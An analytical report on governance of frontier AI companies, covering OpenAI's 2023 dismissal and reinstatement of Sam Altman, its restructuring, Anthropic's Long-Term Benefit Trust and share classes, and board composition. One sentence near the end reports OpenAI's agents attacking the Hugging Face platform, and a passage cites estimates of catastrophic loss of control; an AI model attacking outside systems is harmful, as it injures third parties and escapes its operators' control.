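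That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, took part. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reported that Sutskever recalled Anthropic initially expressing "excitement". Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that he said Anthropic had raised. Toner has called part of this account false, writing that she did not arrange the call and that she disagreed with his recollection that other directors were in favour, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The directors were discussing OpenAI's future leadership with a competitor a day or two after the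 dismissal, which suggests that they had no settled plan for it.

The directors also lost the support of their interim chief executive. Murati campaigned for the return of Altman and Brockman during her two days in the job, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

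On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter to the board, according to Fan and Nguyen. Totals vary between reports, partly because people kept signing, and Good Morning America reported nearly all 800 employees. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. Murati's name was at the top of the letter. Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's removal three days earlier, also signed.

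Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which investors would buy employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale would fall through if the company fell apart. Toner names this as one reason employees supported Altman, along with loyalty to colleagues, attachment to the work and fear of retaliation if he came back anyway. The signatures on the letter don't show who signed out of fear and who signed out of admiration for Altman.

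The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Employees had asked for Taylor by name in their letter, but they had also asked for the whole board to resign. The settlement therefore restored Altman as chief executive but replaced only part of the board that had dismissed him. The new board later ordered an outside review of the dismissal, and Altman rejoined the board less than four months after the settlement.

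### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust had led the board to dismiss Altman and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. It found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The dismissal was within the board's "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".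 Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. Boards often replace chief executives whose conduct doesn't require it, so a director can accept that conclusion and still think the dismissal was right.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Taylor cited this finding in his answer to Toner, but it doesn't contradict her. She had complained that directors could not find out whether the safety processes worked, because they couldn't believe the person who described them. A board can distrust its main source of information without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The finding does, however, rule out the popular story that the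 directors fired Altman to stop a frightening new model.

The review has limits as evidence. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see what WilmerHale concluded about ChatGPT, the Indian test or the disputed approvals. Toner and McCauley complained that even employees could not read the full report. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and finding that he had to leave would have reopened that deal. None of this shows that the review was unfair. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

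Along with the findings, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for staff and additional board committees. The hotline might have helped an employee report the Indian test sooner. Nothing in the announcement required executives to tell directors about a launch in advance, which was the plainest of Toner's complaints. (The Safety and Security Committee came two months later.)

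### Why the decision didn't hold

The most direct explanation is that OpenAI could lose its staff and its funding. The directors controlled a legal entity, but its value lay mostly in its staff and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that his company had the rights it needed to continue the work. If the signatories had followed Altman, the nonprofit would have kept its charter and its authority over a company with almost no employees. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Employees and Microsoft had no formal vote on the chief executive, but together they had something close to a veto.

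Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible. Quitting alone is hard, and most open letters in which employees threaten to resign are probably bluffs. But Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so each employee could expect to keep their colleagues, project and chief executive. The share sale also strengthened the threat. Fortune (2023) noted that critics blamed OpenAI's structure for letting a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting its largest investors. But a duty to consult Microsoft would have let Altman's strongest ally object before the vote, so it might have produced the same result sooner.

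The directors also handled the removal badly, which probably turned a serious revolt into a nearly unanimous one. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she testified that she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Shear, their own choice, couldn't get one that satisfied him either. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. Sutskever, who had expected staff not to feel strongly either way, said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested other people the directors could talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had contacted them, and it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the witnesses himself.

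Toner's defence of the secrecy has some merit. If the directors had opened a formal inquiry in October, Altman would have learned of it, and on a board of six he needed to win over only one of the four to deny them a majority. But they no longer needed surprise once they had voted. They may have stayed quiet after that to protect the executives who had confided in them, or on legal advice. Even so, they could have told employees on Friday afternoon how they had learned about ChatGPT, which Toner first described publicly six months later. They knew this from their own experience and didn't need a confidential source for it.

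Another possible explanation is that the directors were wrong about Altman. Sutskever soon said that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and the new board unanimously backed Altman after the review. But Sutskever said this while the company was at risk of collapse, and he may have regretted the consequences rather than his judgment of Altman. Later testimony has, if anything, strengthened the directors' factual case. Murati said under oath that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, and jurors watched a former director describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). But Murati believed all this and still wanted Altman to remain, so even if the directors were right about his honesty, they may have been wrong to remove him.

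The reversal is poor evidence of whether the directors were right. Employees demanded Altman's return before they had seen the memo or heard from the directors, so they were not judging the evidence. Their threat to leave would probably have worked whether the directors were right or wrong. Nobody can know whether as many employees would have made that threat if the directors had produced specific examples and a successor who was ready to stay. Preparation would surely have improved the directors' chances, though the pressure from Microsoft and the share sale would have remained.

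### Would a vote to withhold a model end the same way?

A decision to hold back a model would probably provoke less resistance than the 2023 dismissal, which took away a leader many employees had chosen to work for. A delay can also be partial and temporary. Directors could ask for two more months of testing, or allow a hosted service for selected customers, and they would not need an interim chief executive to carry it out. They could point to test results, which are easier to share with staff than private complaints about a colleague. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, nothing like the 2023 letter appeared in public. But the company's leadership presented that delay as its own choice, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if directors imposed one.

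A board's order to delay a release may be hard to enforce if the chief executive disagrees, because the board relies on him to carry it out. Its final sanction is to dismiss him, and chief executives and directors across the industry have known since November 2023 that this can fail within a week. If he threatened to resign or treated the vote as a declaration of no confidence, the dispute would soon be about him again. Employees who own shares might side with him, since a long delay could cut revenue and the share price.

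The directors had no opportunity to vote on ChatGPT's release, which is a more basic problem. Toner has objected to the lack of notice, but in that interview she didn't claim that she would have voted against the launch, so the case isn't evidence that an informed board would have withheld it. Still, a board with full legal authority over a company may not be told about its most important release beforehand. Because ChatGPT was a hosted service, the directors could still have ordered it offline after the launch.

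A director considering a vote against management might also look at what happened to the four who did so in 2023. D'Angelo kept his seat, but the other three gave up theirs in a negotiation under pressure from employees and investors, who had no formal right to choose OpenAI's directors.

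## Who appoints and removes the directors?

OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but a new board later backed him. New boards can often reverse earlier votes. Whoever appoints the directors influences all their later votes, including those on who should be chief executive and whether to withhold a model.

The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to appoint them. If the people who appointed a director can also replace that director at any time, the director has to consider their reaction before voting, so the power has an effect even when nobody uses it. A director whom nobody can remove before the end of a fixed term is freer to vote against their wishes. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

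Still, appointing a director is an indirect way to control a decision. Directors owe loyalty to the corporation, not to the person who appointed them, and sometimes vote in ways that person didn't expect. Someone who wants to stop a release by replacing directors also has to learn about the release in time to find and brief new ones.

### The plan to end nonprofit control at OpenAI

Until the restructuring of October 2025, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business, and only its directors could elect or remove directors. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board, and it is common at charities, universities and hospitals. Its weakness is that a temporary majority can become a lasting one. The three directors who remained after the settlement of November 2023 added four more, including Altman, the following March.

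OpenAI's investors had no vote on any of this. In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to restructure as a for-profit company that the nonprofit board would no longer control. OpenAI published its own version of the plan in December. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health and education. The nonprofit would probably have been one of the richest charities in the world, but it would have lost its power over OpenAI's models.

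OpenAI said it wanted to restructure because it needed far more capital than it had expected and investors wanted conventional shares. In spring 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors therefore had considerable influence over how OpenAI would choose its future boards, even though they couldn't elect any directors.

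On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. The for-profit business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares.

### How Class N stock works

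When OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. If every share had carried one vote in the election of directors, the other stockholders could have outvoted the Foundation.

The Foundation keeps control through a special class of shares, called Class N stock, which lets it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time. This right doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's 26% financial stake, which may shrink when OpenAI sells new shares to raise money.

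Certain changes at the company also need the Foundation's written approval. The most important are changes to the rights of Class N stock, since investors could otherwise vote away the Foundation's powers. Even without this requirement, Delaware law would give some protection, because it gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage its special rights. The Foundation could still agree to weaken its own control, perhaps in return for money or under pressure from investors.

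The Foundation's directors decide whether to use its powers, and they still choose their own successors. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of them also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, whose directors they could remove. This overlap makes the Foundation less likely to replace the company's board over a risky release, because its directors would first have to disagree with a decision they had made or accepted as members of that board.

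OpenAI's October 2025 terms may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. This is only a prediction, but OpenAI has already tried once to remove the nonprofit's control to raise money.

### How Anthropic's trust got four of seven seats

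The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of Anthropic's board, and the stockholders elect the rest. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first trustees in 2023, and sitting trustees elect new ones. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee.

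The trustees therefore choose their own successors, as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do, though the short terms let them drop a colleague every year. There may be further rules. In October 2026, loops pointed out that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement could oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

The trust's share of the board grew in stages, as Anthropic had planned when it set up the trust. The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan joined in early 2026, which gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned in May, so their actual majority lasted only briefly. The table follows loops's account of the board on October 7, 2026, before the public offering.

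| Who elects the director | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but only three of the six sitting directors were its appointees, and the tie-breaking rule favoured the chief executive.

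### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and an amended version on November 2. The Legal 500 compared the seven drafts and found that the first had no special share for the founders and that a later one added it. The final structure has five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that only one was for sale.

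| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
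| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |

(Anthropic's Class N is unrelated to OpenAI's, and has almost the opposite function.)

The Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes, however many other shares exist. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the founders' single Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes. The founders can sell their ordinary shares without reducing the 50.1%. The arrangement has no expiry date, but it ends once most of the founders have gone.

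Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. If they deadlock, its votes are cast in proportion to the other stockholders' votes, which in effect leaves the decision to them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the group.

The founders' votes decide the elections for three directors and most matters put to a general stockholder vote, such as a merger, but not the elections for the trust's four seats. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the four directors it elects could do so by majority vote. If they dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board. That would leave him in a stronger formal position than Altman,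 whom OpenAI's directors removed as both chief executive and director in 2023.

The new structure makes it hard for either the trust or the founders to rewrite the company's charter alone. Under Delaware law, the board generally has to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. Directors elected by the trust can block a proposal at the board, and the founders can usually defeat it in the stockholder vote. If the trust's directors and the founders agree on an amendment, outside stockholders can do very little to stop it.

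Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements, including having an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Nominating committees normally look for new directors. If this one also suggests candidates to the trust, Amodei would have some influence over the choice of directors who are supposed to oversee her, though the trustees would have the final say.

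Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has disappeared, Anthropic will have a staggered board, divided into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. Stockholders normally elect only one group a year, so an investor who buys a majority of the shares needs two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Most large American companies have given up staggered boards because these boards make directors less responsive to stockholders. Anthropic wants the delay as protection once the founders can no longer outvote a hostile buyer.

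CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirmed that day that the founders had 50.1% of the vote and that the trust's share elects four of seven directors.

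### Who can override the trust?

The rules for changing the trust determine how secure its control of four seats is. Published accounts of those rules differ, partly because they describe different documents.

An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let stockholders change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, this required either 75% of the voting power, not counting non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own shares, or separate majorities of founders' and preferred stock. The site also says the 75% threshold was due to rise to 85% in November 2025, a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in. A rising threshold makes sense for an experiment, because a company is more likely to need corrections at the start, and later the trust has more power that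 somebody might want to take away.

loops found that the certificate, as amended in September 2026, no longer contained the override. The certificate allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained a way to dissolve the trust. Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

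After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded instead in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He listed this among his main findings but didn't state the majority they would need. Such a power would help explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which lets employees vote only on "certain limited matters". Anthropic writes on the prospectus's cover page that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

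These accounts probably describe different periods, with stockholders able to override the trust before the listing and the founders and employees able to do so now. None of them establishes what majority an override now requires. The old 85% threshold should not be assumed to apply to the listed company, because Anthropic now has share classes that didn't exist when it set that figure.

How much protection the trust offers depends heavily on which groups take part in an override. If outside investors could end the trust alone, they could threaten to do so whenever its directors delayed a profitable model. Requiring the founders to agree would protect against that. But if founders and employees can end the trust together, it offers much less protection against them. They own a lot of stock, and many of them might side with management in a dispute over a delayed release. Requiring a very large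 majority of employees would help, but even that could be reached, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

The trust can stop company decisions only through the directors it elects, since Class T stock has no vote on general matters. Some reports overstate this power. Bilanz's German-language article *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), for example, states that the trust can stop company decisions.

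After OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Anthropic's investors asked whether the same could happen at their company. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. This was a fair answer at the time, since the trust did not yet elect a majority of the board. Today the trust's four directors would have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, if all the seats are filled.

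### One founder at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta's stock, but his ten-vote shares give him a majority of the votes, so he can elect the whole board and remove any director. Outside stockholders have repeatedly voted by large margins for one vote per share, but their proposals failed because he voted against them.

Anthropic's founders are in a similar position in financial terms. According to Financial Express, each of the seven had between 241 and 246 million Class A shares in September, counting some stock options. Together that is roughly 13% of the company, judging by its value at the offering price. They have a majority of general votes, as Zuckerberg does, and theirs is harder to lose. He would lose his majority if he sold enough of his ten-vote shares, while the Class F share keeps its 50.1% whatever the founders sell. (Meta's charter also provides for a staggered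 board if the ten-vote shares ever lose their majority.)

Anthropic's founders have less control over its board than Zuckerberg has over Meta's. Four of them have to agree before they can use their majority, so no one person can replace a director over a disagreement. They also elect only three of the seven directors. Zuckerberg alone could remove a Meta director who opposed him on a release, but Anthropic's founders can't vote out a director elected by the trust unless they first override the trust.

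The closest precedent for Anthropic's trust may be the New York Times Company, where the Ochs-Sulzberger family has a separate class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors and public investors elect the rest. The family has long argued that journalists need protection from owners who want higher profits. Unlike the family, Anthropic's trustees own no stake in the company and did not inherit their positions.

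### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that an agreement signed before the sale would put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never disclosed who sat on this board.

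The founders then spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff about it in spring 2021. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

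DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power after 2014 because Google owned the company, paid for its computing and could refuse to give up control. Google's motives may have been reasonable, since it had spent heavily on DeepMind and would still have had to fund research it no longer controlled. The founders' best opportunity was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement, but they asked for an oversight panel and did not keep voting shares that could elect directors. Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust while they could still set conditions for new investors, and OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the business when investors asked for a change.

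### Should investors be able to remove these directors?

The main argument for keeping investors out of choosing directors rests on the externalities that led Anthropic to create the trust. A director whom investors can remove may approve a model too early for fear of losing the next election. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic tells investors its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, even long-term ones. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning can't easily claim they expected ordinary stockholders' rights.

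According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its structure also makes an unwanted merger or offer for its shares more difficult. Managers like such takeover defences because they help them keep their jobs, but this one also protects the public, since a buyer could take possession of Anthropic's model weights and change its safety policies.

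Directors whom investors can't remove may still have to worry about money. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. A director who wants to delay a model will know about these obligations. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a statement by the chief executive doesn't bind the board. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a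 delay of some months.

Critics object that people who can't be removed aren't accountable to anyone. If Anthropic's trustees chose weak directors, or directors who blocked harmless products for years, neither customers nor the public could vote the trustees out. The trustees also choose their own successors, so over time they may all come to think alike. OpenAI's Foundation has the same problem, although two attorneys general supervise it. Saying that the trustees serve humanity does little to answer the objection, because the public has no way to hold them to it.

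Disclosure seems a better remedy than letting stockholders remove trustees. Stockholders would hold the trustees accountable mostly for lost revenue, which would defeat the purpose of having trustees. Anthropic claims to act for humanity's benefit, so loops argued that it should publish the agreements that govern the trust. It could also publish the trustees' reasons for appointing or removing each director. Outsiders would still have no vote, but they could notice if the trustees had stopped doing their job.

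The objection is more serious for the founders' 50.1% than for the trust. The trustees have no stock in Anthropic, while each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Public investors can't remove the founders, who would lose a great deal from a long delay. The founders may be unusually committed to safety, and they could protect the trust from investors who care less about it. But a trust that the founders and employees can overrule is a weak check on a release that both groups want.

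## Does it matter who sits on the board?

The power to choose directors matters only if different directors would decide differently. People who argue about AI boards tend to ask whether the directors are "independent". That word often covers four properties, and a director can have any one without the rest: independence from management, understanding of the technology, concern for the organisation's mission, and enough time for the work.

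Ilya Sutskever understood OpenAI's models better than almost anyone when he sat on its board in 2023, but he worked for Sam Altman, whose removal he was considering. Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, doesn't work for OpenAI. As a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, he knows a lot about risk, but mostly financial risk, and he also runs a bank. Helen Toner took the mission seriously enough to argue that destroying the company could be consistent with it, but she worked for a university at the time, so overseeing OpenAI was not her main job.

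Commitment to the mission is the hardest of the four to observe. New directors usually praise the mission in the press release announcing their appointment. A vote that cost the company money would be better evidence of commitment, but outsiders rarely learn how directors voted.

The properties can also conflict. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work or have worked for the companies that build them, and may own stock in those companies. A director from outside the industry has fewer such ties but must rely more on management's explanations. A well-paid, full-time director would have enough time for the work but might be less independent for fear of losing the salary.

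### OpenAI's board before and after

In November 2023 three of OpenAI's six directors worked for the company. By October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's board had 11 members, of whom only Altman was an employee. If independence means only that a director isn't part of management, the board has become much more independent. Not For Private Gain accepts that the board passes this narrow test, but argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgement.

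OpenAI's new directors have mostly run large organisations. When Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined in March 2024, OpenAI cited their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. Simo later became an OpenAI executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024 for his knowledge of cybersecurity. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two chief executives, Vince of BNY and David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank, and praised their record of combining innovation with "disciplined governance".

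Chief executives would probably have handled OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman better, since they would surely have asked who would run the company immediately afterwards. But they have spent their careers in organisations where launching a product is normally good news. It's unclear whether they would be quicker or slower than Helen Toner and her colleagues to oppose a launch that management wanted.

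The board's technical knowledge has moved from insiders to outsiders. In 2023 it came mainly from Sutskever and Greg Brockman, both employees. The two AI safety researchers on the 2026 board are Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano. Neither works for OpenAI, so they can question a safety report without contradicting a boss. But they see much less of the company's daily work than Sutskever did.

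### The two directors outside the company's board

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. Because they attend the company's meetings, they hear about its problems directly, whereas a wholly separate nonprofit board might know as little about launches as the 2023 directors did. But the nine would find it awkward to overrule themselves, and they owe duties to two organisations. The restructuring agreements with California and Delaware require them to take annual training on those duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but doesn't remove it.

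The agreements also require some separation between the two boards. Kolter, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), may sit only on the nonprofit's board, though he has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The rule sets a number and not a proportion, so adding directors to both boards lowers the share who serve only on the nonprofit's. When Vélez and Vince joined both, Kolter went from being one of eight directors on the nonprofit's board to one of ten.

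Christiano filled the second seat on September 9, 2026, several weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions, and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

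In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and a 15% risk over three years, that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

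On their website *OpenAI Report Card*, critics of the restructuring dismiss the appointment as the bare minimum and suspect it was a public relations move after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They may be right about the timing. But his vote on the committee counts the same no matter why he was appointed, and a director who has published such estimates would be embarrassed to quietly approve a dangerous release.

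The limits of his position are more worrying than the motive for it. Christiano and Kolter, the two AI safety researchers on the Foundation's board, may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but can't vote there. They can vote on the Foundation's board, where the other nine members can outvote them, and on the SSC. In November 2025 the SSC had three members besides Kolter, all of whom sat on both boards. If its membership is otherwise unchanged, the two researchers need one of those three to form a majority.

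Time may be the scarcest of the four properties on this committee. Its members are all part-time, and Christiano remains an adviser at a government AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had a chief executive or any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI Group must supply the Foundation with people and resources at no cost, but the agreement that covers this is private. An expert director can spot a weak argument in a safety report, but finding out what the report left out takes many more hours and usually requires staff.

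### Who replaced Anthropic's first trustees

Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust in 2023 and left in April 2024 for a government post. Anthropic originally planned for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Financial Express reported that the November 2026 prospectus listed largely the same areas.

| Trustee | Served | Background |
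|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023– | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research institute |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–2024 | AI safety researcher |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global development charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023–2026 | Leader of effective altruism organisations |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025– | Head of the Center for a New American Security |
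| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January–August 2026 | Former judge and head of a foreign policy institute |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026– | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026– | Harvard astrophysicist |

One of the five seats was still empty when Stubbs joined, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

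After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz complained that the trust still looked like a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. The table supports his view of the present trustees, none of whom made a career in AI safety. It gives less support to the stronger claim that establishment figures replaced a board of safety specialists. Christiano was the only one of the original five who had mainly done technical safety research, and he left within a year. The later departures weakened the trust's ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members think AI could cause a catastrophe. Robinson had led organisations in that movement, and his successors come from institutions with much broader concerns.

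Anthropic has given a reason for each choice. It wanted Fontaine for his experience of national security and Cuéllar for his understanding of governments and geopolitics. It said that Bernanke had studied and managed an economic crisis, and argued that AI may have larger economic effects than any other modern technology. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs, who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

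There is a good case for trustees of this sort. Their main job is to choose directors, which takes judgement about people more than knowledge of neural networks. Their reputations also don't depend on Anthropic, and executives know that if a former chair of the Federal Reserve resigned in protest, it would be front-page news. But the trustees also help review Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is technical work, and a trust without a safety researcher will need to get that expertise elsewhere, preferably from outside the company.

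Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which raises a doubt about trustees' independence. No public evidence suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. But if a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job at Anthropic, other trustees may hesitate to displease the company. Requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before joining Anthropic would solve most of this problem and have few drawbacks.

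The directors have changed in a similar way. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants in AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, left Anthropic's board in 2024, when the trust appointed Jay Kreps, the head of a software company. Another director, Reed Hastings, co-founded Netflix. Chris Liddell, also a director, was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and then a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Anthropic (2026) said it valued Liddell's judgement in governance when stakes are high.

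Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, probably has the most relevant experience for a release decision. He is a physician who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which Anthropic gave as a reason for appointing him to its board. Drug companies run trials for years and sometimes abandon a product after spending heavily on it. But a regulator decides whether a medicine goes on sale, and Anthropic's directors have no equivalent regulator to rely on.

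Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, chairs the company's board. Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that companies often create when an executive is chair. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither has a background in AI research. The best-known AI researcher on the board is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so outside directors who doubt his technical judgement need advice from someone who doesn't report to him.

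### Evidence from other industries

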